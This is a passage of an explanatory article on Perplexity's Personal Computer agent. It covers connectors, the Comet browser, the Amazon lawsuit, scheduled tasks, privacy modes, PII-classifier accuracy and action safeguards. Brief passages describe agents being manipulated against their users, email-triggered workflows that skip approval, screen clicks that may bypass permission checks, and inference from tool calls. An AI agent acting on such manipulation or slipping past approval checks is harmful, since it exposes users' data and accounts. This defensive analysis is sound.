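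Perplexity advertises more than 400 connectors, including Slack, Notion, GitHub, Outlook, Jira, Stripe and Dropbox. According to the March release notes in Releasebot's collection, this figure covers only ready-made connectors that Perplexity has selected, not ones that users add.

The agent's capabilities vary by service. In Slack, the agent can send messages and create, edit or delete canvases, which are Slack's shared documents. The PitchBook and FactSet connectors provide financial data to customers who already have a licence.

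Since March, subscribers have also been able to add their own connectors through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. Since July, they have been able to give Computer a key to any service's API, and Perplexity says it keeps the key out of the agent's sandbox. These options suit a company with its own software but don't help with a local shop whose website has no API.

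### Comet

Comet fills much of that gap. Perplexity released the browser for Mac and Windows in July 2025, at first only for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It made the browser free that October, then released versions for Android in November 2025 and iPhone in March 2026. Comet is based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, so most websites work normally in it.

Comet's built-in assistant works from screenshots of the page. According to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), during a purchase on Amazon the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. When Personal Computer uses Comet, it can work on any site where the user has already logged in.

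Castellano calls Comet Personal Computer's built-in browser, but MacRumors says users pair it with the app, so it may need a separate installation.

### How the two routes compare

Connectors are usually faster than Comet. Adding that meeting to Google Calendar takes one request through a connector. In Comet, the agent has to open the calendar, click on the day, type the details and save them, and it may need a new screenshot after each action.

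They are also more reliable, because an API has a documented format and companies tend to announce changes to it in advance. A website can change without warning, and a cookie notice or CAPTCHA can stop the agent partway through a task. Both methods fail when a login expires.

Comet's advantage is that it can open almost any site, including those of small businesses that will never have a connector. It can also use functions that a service offers on its website but not through its API.

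Connectors make access easier to limit. According to Perplexity's *Using the Connector for Slack*, the agent can reach only the channels and messages that the user can open in Slack. Since August, users have also been able to set individual connector actions to "Always ask", so the agent can draft an email freely but needs approval to send it. Even so, a connector that searches a mailbox may be able to read years of private email.

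In a logged-in Comet session, the website generally treats the agent's clicks as the user's own, so an agent that only needs to check an order could also cancel it or change the delivery address. Company administrators can restrict what Comet's agent does, but the website enforces no such limit. Security researchers have found ways to make Comet act against its user's interests.

It therefore makes sense to use a connector where one exists and keep Comet for everything else.

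### Amazon's lawsuit

A connector works only while the service allows it, because the service runs the API and can withdraw access. Comet can work without the service's permission, and Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a short text that identifies a browser to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

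Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, reported that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both federal and state law. Perplexity argues that the customer's permission is enough because the assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to shop there.

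Amazon won a temporary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued, and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, Retail Insight Network reported.

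On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the ban. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with help from Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled before on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that blocking Comet "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

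Two civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the lawsuit continues. These rulings concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon could still win the case.

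The August decision doesn't require websites to admit AI agents. A shop can still try to detect and block them, or close the accounts of customers who use them. The court also limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

One of those facts was that Comet ran on the customer's own computer. If the agent instead used a browser in Perplexity's cloud sandbox, Perplexity's machines would contact Amazon. A court might see that differently, but the Ninth Circuit didn't decide the question.

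### Scheduled and triggered work

Computer can also run tasks on a schedule, without a new request each time. The user describes the task in ordinary language, such as "every Monday at 9am, pull our sales pipeline from Salesforce and post a summary in Slack". Computer then proposes a schedule and waits for the user to confirm it. According to Perplexity's *Scheduled Tasks in Computer*, the task runs in the cloud, so the user's laptop can be closed.

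A scheduled task can run at most once an hour. Each run uses credits, and an hourly task runs about 720 times a month, compared with 30 for a daily one.

Most scheduled tasks start a new agent each time, with no knowledge of the conversation in which the user set them up, so the instructions need to be complete. For example, an agent told to "check those three suppliers again" may not know which suppliers the user means.

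Tasks that operate a browser or create a document run in what Perplexity calls "attended" mode, which provides the earlier conversation or more tools. Perplexity's description doesn't include a requirement that somebody be watching, although the name suggests one.

If the agent gets stuck, it marks the task "Needs attention" and notifies the user. It asks the user to reconnect an expired connector and may stop the task after repeated failures. If the account is out of credits, Computer skips the run and retries it a few times.

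Computer sends no notification when it finds nothing new. This avoids pointless messages, but a user who hears nothing has to check the task's history to see whether the task ran. For an important job, it's safer to ask for a short report every time.

In October, Perplexity added Automations to Computer on the web, which runs jobs on a schedule or in response to events in connected apps. In one of the company's examples, a supplier's email about a delay prompts Computer to identify the affected orders and draft a recovery plan. An automation can build on its earlier runs, for example to compare today's prices with yesterday's. It can also pause for review before taking an action with serious consequences.

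Perplexity lists files among the triggers Computer can monitor, along with email, calendars and flight status, but doesn't specify whether this includes files on the Mac. A service such as Dropbox can notify Computer of a new file through its connector. For an ordinary Mac folder, the Mac app would have to monitor changes itself.

Users can also start a job by forwarding an email to Computer, a feature Perplexity added in August. Computer reads the thread and replies only to the person who forwarded it.

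### Starting and approving work from an iPhone

A user away from the Mac can start a task on an iPhone and have the Mac do the parts that need its files. For example, someone on a train could ask for an update to a presentation in the Mac's Documents folder. Castellano says users can also pause or adjust tasks running on a Mac mini.

Since May, Perplexity has notified users when the agent needs approval or a decision, and these notifications can go to their phones. Users should therefore be able to approve a step without returning to the Mac, though a task that needs approval at midnight may still wait until morning.

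With remote control, someone with access to the user's phone or account might be able to reach the files on the Mac. Perplexity uses two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, but sources differ on when it applies. Castellano says it protects sessions on a Mac mini, while AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* says sensitive actions require it.

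All of this requires the Mac to be available. Cult of Mac reported that in the hybrid mode Perplexity released in September, a task started on an iPhone can use the Mac only if the Mac is on and running the Perplexity app.

### When the Mac sleeps or goes offline

Perplexity hasn't explained what happens to a task if the Mac falls asleep partway through. The task might fail, pause until the Mac wakes up, or continue in the cloud as far as it can.

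Anthropic is more specific about its own desktop agent. According to its *Desktop scheduled tasks*, a task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake, and if the computer sleeps through the scheduled time, the agent skips that run. A setting can keep the computer awake, but closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* likewise tells users to leave the computer on and the app running when a task needs local files.

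Personal Computer probably has the same limits, because a sleeping Mac doesn't keep ordinary apps running. The Mac does wake briefly for some updates. For a Mac on battery power, Apple's *Turn Power Nap on or off on Mac* lists updates such as new Mail messages and Calendar changes, but not work by other companies' apps.

If the Mac loses its internet connection, jobs that use only the cloud and connectors continue, but jobs that need the Mac's files have to wait. The exception is the local-first mode that Hall covered in October, which lets the agent keep working with files already on the Mac, though it can't check a website or send an email while offline.

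### Why Perplexity recommends a Mac mini

A Mac mini can keep running more easily than a laptop because it stays plugged in, in one place, and has no lid to close. MacRumors reported in April that Perplexity recommended it for work that needs a persistent machine or secure access to local files and apps.

Castellano writes that the agent on a Mac mini keeps working "even when your laptop is closed". This is because the mini is a second computer, so someone who owns only a MacBook doesn't get the same benefit.

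A second computer has its own files and logins. A spreadsheet saved only on the MacBook isn't on the mini, so the user has to copy it or sync it through a service such as iCloud Drive. Comet on the mini also needs to be logged in to any website the agent will use.

Any compatible Mac that stays awake should do the same job, including an old iMac. And many jobs don't need a Mac at all:

| Job | What it uses | Does a Mac have to be awake? |
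|---|---|---|
| Summarise new email each morning | Gmail connector | No |
| Watch competitors' public prices | Web search | No |
| Update a spreadsheet in Google Drive | Google Drive connector | No |
| Sort the Downloads folder every night | Files on the Mac | Yes |
| Send a text through Messages | An app on the Mac | Yes |
| Check an account already logged in to Comet on the Mac | The Mac's browser session | Yes |

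All the examples in Perplexity's guide to scheduled tasks, such as checking Gmail for replies from investors, can run in the cloud alone. It makes sense to try these before buying a Mac mini for the agent.

9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac* reports that Apple featured Perplexity in its launch of the M6 Mac mini. A Perplexity spokesperson quoted in MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026) said Apple had also mentioned the company on an earnings call.

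### Example: a nightly price check

Suppose a café owner keeps a spreadsheet on a Mac mini of 20 products and the price she last paid for each. Her wholesaler has no connector and shows its prices only to logged-in customers. She wants the agent to check the prices at 2 a.m. and email her a summary of any changes.

It isn't certain that she can schedule this. Perplexity's guide describes scheduled tasks as cloud jobs that use connectors, and doesn't mention files on a Mac. But the company announced in March that Personal Computer would respond to triggers around the clock, and tasks from an iPhone can already reach the Mac. A trial run would show whether it works before she relies on it.

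If it works, the job would probably start on Perplexity's servers, which would send the Mac app a request to read the spreadsheet. The agent would then open the wholesaler's site in Comet, where the owner is already logged in, and look up each product. If each product takes four actions of five seconds each, all 20 would take nearly seven minutes. An API might return the same prices in a second or two, but the difference hardly matters for an overnight job.

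A model on the servers would compare the new prices with the old ones and write the summary. The agent could then send it through the Gmail connector, even if Mail isn't open on the Mac.

Several things could go wrong while she is asleep. The wholesaler's site may have logged her out, and may require a code from her phone before the agent can log back in. If she has set Gmail to "Always ask", the finished summary will wait for her approval. She can avoid this by approving the action for the whole thread, because later runs inherit that permission. The agent may also mistake the price of a case of milk for the price of one bottle. If the summary links to each product page, she can check any price that looks odd.

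She could also make the job depend less on the Mac. If she moved the spreadsheet to Google Drive, the agent could read it through a connector, and only the price check would still need Comet on the mini. If the wholesaler also made its prices public, the browser in the cloud sandbox could probably check them, and the Mac could be off all night.

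## Which data and computation stay on the Mac

In the May design, the café owner's spreadsheet would stay in its folder on the Mac mini, but its contents would go to Perplexity's servers because the model that compared the prices ran there. Perplexity has since added two alternatives. Hybrid compute, released on 1 September 2026, uses a model on the Mac for the sensitive steps of a task and a cloud model to plan it. Local-first mode, released on 20 October, runs the planning on the Mac too and uses the cloud only with the user's permission.

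Neither replaced the cloud agent. According to Voorhees, users now choose in the Mac app whether a job starts in the cloud or on the Mac.

| | May design | Hybrid compute | Local-first mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the orchestrator runs | Perplexity's servers | Perplexity's servers | The Mac |
| Which model reads private files | A cloud model | A local model, unless the user shares the data | A local model, unless the user shares the data |
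| What leaves the Mac | Whatever the cloud model needs to read | The request, and anything the Privacy Gate or the user lets through | What the user approves, such as a web search |
| Works offline | No | No | Yes, with local files and apps |
| macOS | 14 or later | 15 or later, on Apple silicon | No version given at launch |
| Memory | No minimum given | 24GB minimum, 32GB recommended | 36GB recommended |

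### From May to September

Gadget Hacks complained that the original design left it unclear which data stayed on the device and which went to Perplexity or its model suppliers.

Perplexity announced a different approach on 2 June at the Computex trade show. LeoDex's *Perplexity Hybrid Inference Splits AI Work Between Device and Cloud* describes a compact model on the user's device that would determine which information was sensitive and which tasks needed a frontier model. Simple jobs, such as summarising a document, would stay on the device. According to Fla's *Perplexity Computer adds hybrid agentic inference for local and cloud AI*, the system would support Intel and Nvidia chips and arrive in July.

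Perplexity took longer than that to release its first local agent, which wasn't for the Mac. On 25 August it released Portable Computer, a version of Computer for Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop and for Linux computers with Nvidia RTX graphics cards. Nuñez (2026) reported in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* that the model, the files and the work can all stay on the machine. Portable Computer needs at least 24 gigabytes of video memory and asks for approval before sending part of a task to the cloud. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* pointed out that a supposedly local system is much less private if it quietly uses the cloud whenever a task gets difficult.

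Hybrid compute reached the Mac a week later. Unlike Portable Computer, which starts on the user's hardware and uses the cloud for help, it starts in the cloud and sends steps to the Mac. Under the June plan, a local model would have directed the work. A cloud model now does that, so it has to receive some description of the job before the Mac can do its part.

### One task in hybrid compute

In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer updating a draft brief needed public case law from the web and facts from privileged case files on a Mac.

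The user first chooses a cloud orchestrator and a local model. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* that Perplexity picks any other cloud models. The user then types a request, which a classifier on the Mac reads before it leaves the computer. Perplexity, quoted by 9to5Mac, says the classifier replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, and that the originals are restored when the answer comes back. A request about "Helen Marsh" might reach the server as a request about "person 1".

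The orchestrator gives the search for case law to a cloud sub-agent and the work on the case files to a sub-agent on the Mac. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told Nuñez that the work on the files runs entirely on the Mac: "None of those tokens go to the cloud."

The Privacy Gate checks what leaves the Mac. It uses the same classifier, and MacTech reports that it covers prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs. Logs matter because a record that the agent opened "Marsh divorce settlement.pdf" would reveal private information even if the file itself never left the Mac.

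When the gate finds something sensitive, it can keep the step on the Mac, mask the details, refuse the action or ask the user, according to Chawake. Passwords and other credentials, payment card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment, though Perplexity hasn't specified which of the four responses that means. Other reports describe only asking the user, who can either keep the step local or allow the data to be sent to a cloud model. The gate may handle clear cases automatically and ask about the rest.

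Before the work begins, users can also review the files the system plans to keep on the Mac, in case it has missed an important one, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*.

Some information has to go back to the cloud because the local and cloud parts of the job depend on each other. In the lawyer's case, the local model read the privileged files and turned the facts into anonymised legal questions. Perplexity says only those questions left the Mac.

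It's less clear what happens when a job starts on an iPhone. In another demonstration, the founder of a pottery shop asked for a marketing analysis while away from her studio. Her Mac there processed customer interviews and revenue data, and Computer combined the results with competitors' public prices. If she read the analysis on her phone, it probably passed through Perplexity's servers, including the private findings. Perplexity also hasn't explained whether the classifier, which is part of the Mac app, checks a request typed on a phone before the cloud receives it.

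All of this comes from Perplexity's own descriptions and demonstrations. Voorhees said hybrid compute would be a big step forward if it works as advertised, but he hadn't yet tried it.

### The local models and the memory they need

At launch, most reports listed three local models: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, and a version of the Qwen model that Perplexity had trained further and recommended. But 9to5Mac quoted instructions on Perplexity's website to download "PPLX Qwen 3.8 27B", which isn't on that list. Perplexity may have been changing models around the time of the launch.

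The numbers 35B and 27B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. These sizes largely determine how much memory a Mac needs. The parameters of a 12-billion-parameter model take up about 6 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, according to *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a study of small models in agents. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes and a 35-billion-parameter model about 17.5. The Mac also needs memory for the text the model is processing, macOS and any open apps.

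That explains Perplexity's stated minimum of 24 gigabytes of memory. The company's fact sheet misleadingly says hybrid compute works on any Apple silicon Mac with macOS 15 or later and needs no new hardware. Macs with 8 or 16 gigabytes can't run it, so many people who could use the agent in May would have to buy a new Mac to keep their files out of the cloud.

VentureBeat asked Staff whether customers objected to running a Chinese model on their machines. He replied that a model running locally doesn't send data to another country, and that Perplexity can evaluate the model itself because its weights are public. The first point addresses the worry about where data goes, but the second is weaker because even a careful evaluation can miss bad behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

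### How accurate the classifier is

Perplexity trained the classifier with its in-house Secure Intelligence Institute and released it publicly, so outsiders can test it. It's a small model, with about 600 million parameters. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, the page that documents it, lists nine categories:

- names of people
- postal addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses
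- private dates
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords
- other personal data

Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX* gives test results for the compressed version that the company recommends for Apple silicon. On 13,479 test documents, that version had a recall of 74.8% and a precision of 41.0%, both counted by character. It found about three-quarters of the personal data, but well over half of what it flagged wasn't personal data according to the test's labels. The full-size version did no better, so compression doesn't explain the errors.

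On ai4privacy, a separate collection of 47,728 documents, the same classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 95%, compared with 53% on the first test. A gap that large suggests that performance depends heavily on the kind of text. Perplexity doesn't describe the 13,479 documents in the first test, so it's hard to know which result is closer to what a user would get with contracts, emails and bank statements.

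A miss can send private data to the cloud. A false alarm interrupts the user unnecessarily or gives a harmless step to a weaker model, and people who see many false alarms tend to stop reading them. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of ordinary text. Its evaluation therefore adjusts each detector until it wrongly flags a category in only 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measures how much personal data it still finds. The same measurement for Perplexity's classifier would be more useful than either F1 score.

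Overall scores can also hide a severe weakness with one type of data, according to *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark that covers 51 types in 25 languages. Perplexity hasn't published results for each of the nine categories its *pplx-pii-masking* classifier covers, but an example in its instructions for running the classifier on a server is a small hint that it may be weaker on passwords. The classifier found all eight kinds of personal data in the sample text, with at least 92% confidence for seven of them but only 43% for the password.

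The same instructions mention a false alarm in which the classifier labeled the letters "SSN" as an account number, also with about 43% confidence. They suggest filtering out low-confidence flags if such mistakes are a problem. A filter just strict enough to remove that false alarm would also have removed the flag on the password. This is only one example, and the Mac app may have separate rules for passwords.

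The classifier can take 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 English words. If a longer text goes to the server version in one piece, the software checks only the beginning and reports no error. Perplexity's software avoids this by splitting the text into overlapping pieces. The Mac app presumably does the same, but a company that builds its own tool with the classifier could easily miss the problem.

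### Confidential material without personal data

The classifier would not flag a sentence like "We will accept any offer above $40 million," because it contains no name, address or account number. Yet disclosing that sentence could seriously weaken the user's position in a negotiation.

In one of Perplexity's own demonstrations, a private equity associate's agent reworked a financial model using confidential projections from a company's management. Such forecasts of sales and profit margins usually contain no personal data.

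Such a file is protected only if the orchestrator sends the work to the Mac. Nuñez describes a broad rule that anything touching private files or local data goes to the local sub-agent. If Perplexity applies that rule to every file, the projections are safe from a cloud model whatever they contain. But Perplexity says in its fact sheet that the work moves to the Mac when a step "involves sensitive data". That rule is narrower, and it protects the projections only if somebody or something recognises them as sensitive.

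The classifier also scores the sensitivity of a whole conversation from 0 to 1, which might help but is of little use at present. Perplexity warns that the score is a weak guide, with text full of personal data scoring only about 0.02 to 0.12.

A summary can also reveal confidential information from the original files, even if it names nobody. Suppose a lawyer's files concern a maker of insulin pumps, and the local model sends out the anonymised question "Can a maker of insulin pumps delay a recall until its takeover is complete?" Few companies make insulin pumps, so anyone who read the question would learn that one of them has a faulty product and a secret deal. The local model could leave out the pumps, the recall or the takeover, but each of those may affect the legal answer, so hiding more of the client's situation makes the research less useful.

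Several messages can also identify a person in combination even if none does alone, as *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues via Entity-Aware Evidence Accumulation* (2026) describes. A job title in one message, a home town in the next and a rare illness in a third may be enough. A detector that examines each message separately can't catch this. Perplexity hasn't disclosed whether the Privacy Gate keeps track of what it has already let through.

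The agent's actions can themselves reveal information about the user. If the cloud orchestrator has the Mac search for a letter from an oncologist and the search succeeds, the result shows that the user has such a letter, even if the orchestrator never receives its text. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) sets up an attack of this kind, in which a model tries to infer facts about invented users from records of an agent's tool calls.

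### How small miss rates add up

A gate that catches most sensitive items can still be likely to miss at least one in a document that contains many. Suppose, as an illustration, that the gate catches each item with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then catches all *n* items with probability *r*ⁿ. With a recall of 98% and 50 items, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two out of three such documents would leak at least one item. To have a 95% chance of catching all 50, the gate would need a recall of about 99.9%.

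The classifier's recall on Perplexity's 13,479 test documents was 74.8%, well below either figure. That rate doesn't fit the formula directly because it is measured by character instead of by item. A classifier that flags most of an address but misses the house number scores well by character and still leaks the house number. If 74.8% were also the rate for whole items, the chance of catching all of them in a set of ten would be about 5%.

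Real misses also tend to cluster. If the classifier doesn't recognise the format of a firm's client numbers, it may miss all of them, but it may miss nothing in a document that uses a familiar format. More documents would then be free of misses than the formula predicts, and the rest would contain more misses.

The calculation applies only to text that is about to leave the Mac. If the local sub-agent reads a 50-item document and nothing from it goes to the cloud, the classifier's misses don't matter. Keeping the whole step on the Mac is therefore much safer for a confidential file than masking the file and sending it.

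### Perplexity's safeguards

Perplexity's answer to possible classifier mistakes is that users can review the chosen files and decide where each sensitive part runs. Engadget quotes Staff as saying "ultimately the user needs to be able to decide what solution fits for them".

The review should catch an obvious mistake, such as a confidential contract the system has marked as safe to share. It helps less once the task is running. The private equity demonstration ran for about 40 minutes without human input, so someone who checked the files at the start wouldn't have seen each message the local sub-agent sent afterwards.

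Companies have more control because an administrator can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation, rather than leaving the decision to a hurried employee, and can see a full record of what leaves each device. A law firm could use the record to find out that a client's details had gone to the cloud, and perhaps tell the client, but it couldn't undo the disclosure.

### Local-first mode

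Local-first mode removes several of these problems because the orchestrator also runs on the Mac. Hall reports that planning, reasoning and file processing can all happen there, and that files go to the cloud only if the user approves. The agent can still work in Mac apps with permission. It could sort the Downloads folder from the earlier example without sending any file names to Perplexity.

Users can choose between Qwen 3.6 and PPLX Pro, Perplexity's further-trained version of Qwen. Bonifacic (2026) writes in *Perplexity makes it easier to run AI workflows* that the mode is for Macs with at least 36 gigabytes of memory. Voorhees calls that figure a recommendation, so a Mac with 32 gigabytes may still be able to run it, perhaps slowly.

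The agent still needs the cloud to browse the web or use online apps, and a web search can itself reveal private information. Someone who asks the agent to check the side effects of every drug in a medical record has to let it search for those drugs. The user's permission is a much stronger safeguard if the request shows exactly what will be sent than if it only mentions searching the web. Launch reports don't describe the request's wording.

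An email sent through Mail also leaves the Mac, even if a local model wrote it. Local-first mode controls what reaches cloud models, but the recipient and the email provider still receive the message.

### What local models give up

When Engadget asked whether Perplexity had compared hybrid compute with a fully cloud system, Staff answered that "a fully frontier output is going to almost always be better". He added that some people don't need the most powerful models for their work and may care more about privacy or cost.

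Perplexity's figures suggest that the loss depends on the task. On the company's test of knowledge work, a 27-billion-parameter local model scored 82.6%, and 85.4% after further training. The scores are respectable, but Perplexity both designed the test and trained the model, so an independent result would be more convincing.

A model of the same size did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. It scored 59.6% on its own and 73.0% with help from a cloud model on the harder parts. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on 1 October with 87.6%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 87.3%. The two sets of tests used different software to run the agents, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the cloud model's help seems to have closed about half of the gap with Claude Opus 5.5. That help requires sending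 part of the work off the machine.

It's also uncertain how well these scores apply to the Mac. Portable Computer offered 27-billion-parameter models from the start, while most reports of hybrid compute list 35-billion-parameter models, and the launch reports don't give the size of PPLX Pro. Users can also choose the much smaller Gemma model, which will probably perform worse.

Other researchers have shrunk the gap a lot through careful design. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for running a personal AI on the user's own devices, came within 3.2 percentage points of the best cloud model at about one 800th of the API cost per query. The paper also shows that simply swapping one model for another works badly, because an agent's prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings usually suit the cloud model they were written for. Improving only the prompts closed 5 points of the gap. Using frontier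 models to redesign the whole set-up in advance closed 13 to 32 points, and the finished agent then ran entirely on the device.

This is encouraging for Perplexity, which controls both the agent and the further training of its local model. It may also explain why the company recommends its own version of Qwen over the original.

Another way to divide the work is to have a cloud model write a program that runs on the user's device. The cloud model never reads the data, but the program fails when a task needs interpretation, such as deciding whether an email is a complaint. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* adds a small local model to answer these narrow questions, while the cloud model does the difficult planning. This raised success rates by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Hybrid compute relies on much the same idea, and it probably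 works best when the private step is simple, such as pulling dates out of a contract.

A large local model can also take up much of a Mac's memory and processing power, as Chawake notes, and may run more slowly than a cloud model. The Mac app shows how much processor and memory the local model is using. Local work uses no credits, so some users will accept slower speeds.

### Retention and training

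Once data reaches the cloud, its privacy depends on how long Perplexity and its suppliers keep it and what they do with it. This matters most for the May design, but it also applies to anything that leaves the Mac in the two newer modes.

Nuñez pressed Perplexity on whether it trains its models on customers' data. Staff pointed to incognito mode and an opt-out setting. A spokesperson said Perplexity was "not using it for post training" anywhere in the world, and promised more detail about accounts outside the enterprise plan.

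These answers are hard to reconcile. If Perplexity never trains on the data, it's unclear what users are opting out of. The spokesperson may have meant only the data from hybrid compute, or only post-training, the later stage of a model's training. Until the company clarifies this, it's safer for Pro or Max subscribers who don't want to contribute training data to switch the setting off.

Enterprise customers can get a firmer promise, because their contracts can include zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep data after processing it. A law firm would need to check whether that promise also covers the outside companies whose models the agent uses, and features such as Brain that are designed to retain information.

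Neither answer covers how long Perplexity keeps an ordinary subscriber's files and conversations. Opting out of training doesn't delete them. For a document that should never be on anyone else's server, local-first mode is the safest of the three designs, provided the user refuses every cloud request and the Mac has enough memory to run it.

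## How its actions are limited, and what can go wrong

An agent that keeps every file on the Mac can still overwrite the wrong one, and an agent with a Gmail connector can write to the wrong person. Perplexity describes seven safeguards that limit the harm:

| Safeguard | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Cloud sandbox | Code from one task reaching another task or the user's Mac |
| Seatbelt, a part of macOS | A program on the Mac opening files or connections outside its rules |
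| Approval of sensitive actions | A wrong email, deletion or purchase, if the user spots the error |
| Activity log | Nothing at the time, but the user can trace an error afterwards |
| Kill switch | Any steps the agent hasn't taken yet |
| Two-factor authentication on a Mac mini | A stranger who has only the user's password |
| Administrators' controls | An employee loosening the company's rules on sensitive data |

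### Confinement in the cloud and on the Mac

The cloud sandbox, SPACE, is probably the strongest of these limits. If the agent downloads a harmful program during its research, the program can ruin that task's files but can't easily get out of the task's virtual machine. SPACE also keeps passwords and keys outside that machine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), so the program would find none to steal.

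On the Mac, Perplexity uses Seatbelt, Apple's system for confining programs. If the agent tries something it shouldn't, Staff told Nuñez, "it'll just point blank stop it and it'll request permission from the user."

A developer gives Seatbelt a set of rules for a program, and the core of macOS checks the program's actions against them. The check doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement, so it still applies if the model is confused or manipulated. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an attempt to read a forbidden file fails with the message "Operation not permitted", and network traffic can reach only approved addresses, according to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*. Willison's (2025) *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can write only to folders the user has approved and has no outgoing network access by default.

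Perplexity hasn't published its Seatbelt rules. They are probably looser than those for a coding agent, because Personal Computer has to work with other apps and websites. Staff's September comments were about local work in hybrid compute, so the May release may not have had the same protection. He said that Perplexity didn't offer a "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without restrictions, but that he wouldn't be surprised if it eventually allowed one for certain people.

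### What confinement doesn't cover

A sandbox limits what code can reach directly. It doesn't limit what the agent does through accounts it has permission to use.

Suppose the agent uses the Gmail connector to email a salary spreadsheet to the wrong Maria. The sandbox would not prevent this, because it is meant to stop code from escaping and passwords from leaking. Gmail would send the email because the request was valid and came from an authorised connector.

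The same problem exists on the Mac. Seatbelt can keep the agent's own program out of a folder, but if the agent is allowed to operate Mail, it can send email under Mail's permissions. *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine*, an article from Brightwave, a company that builds research agents, similarly argues that a hijacked agent can do only limited damage in a disposable container with no real credentials, but much more in a user's own folders and apps.

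### Which actions need approval

When the agent has permission to take an action, the main remaining safeguard is the user's approval. Perplexity promised in March that sensitive actions would need approval, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Personal Computer' Lets AI Agents Access Your Local Files*. OODA Loop reported that all actions would, which is hard to believe because sorting a Downloads folder could then take hundreds of approvals.

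Perplexity's help article mentions "sensitive steps" without listing them, so the best evidence of what they include comes from outside the company. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, a security firm's assessment of the cloud agent, says that sending, deleting and buying require confirmation. For Comet's assistant, ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* lists logging in to a site and completing a purchase. Evoke Security (2025) also includes calendar changes among Comet's sensitive actions.

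Personal Computer therefore probably asks before it sends, deletes or buys something. There's no good evidence on whether it asks before renaming, moving or editing files in a connected folder.

The confirmation step also has exceptions. Adversa AI says it doesn't restrict "connector-initiated workflows", which presumably means jobs that start with an event such as a new email. Those jobs arguably need approval most, because a stranger can start one by sending an email and the user may not be watching. In Perplexity's competitor-research example, Computer also emails the finished slides from Gmail without further prompting, though the user's original request may have counted as approval.

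The limits on Personal Computer's actions may also fail to cover clicks on the screen. Anthropic warns that its desktop agent, Cowork, clicks and types on the screen without the permission checks that apply to its other tools. A rule that covers a "send email" command doesn't automatically cover a click on a button labelled "Send". Perplexity hasn't explained how Personal Computer handles this.

As with cloud requests in local-first mode, approval works best when the user can see the details, here Maria's full address and the attachment's name.

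### "Auditable and reversible"

Perplexity describes the agent's actions as auditable and reversible. Both words are only partly accurate.

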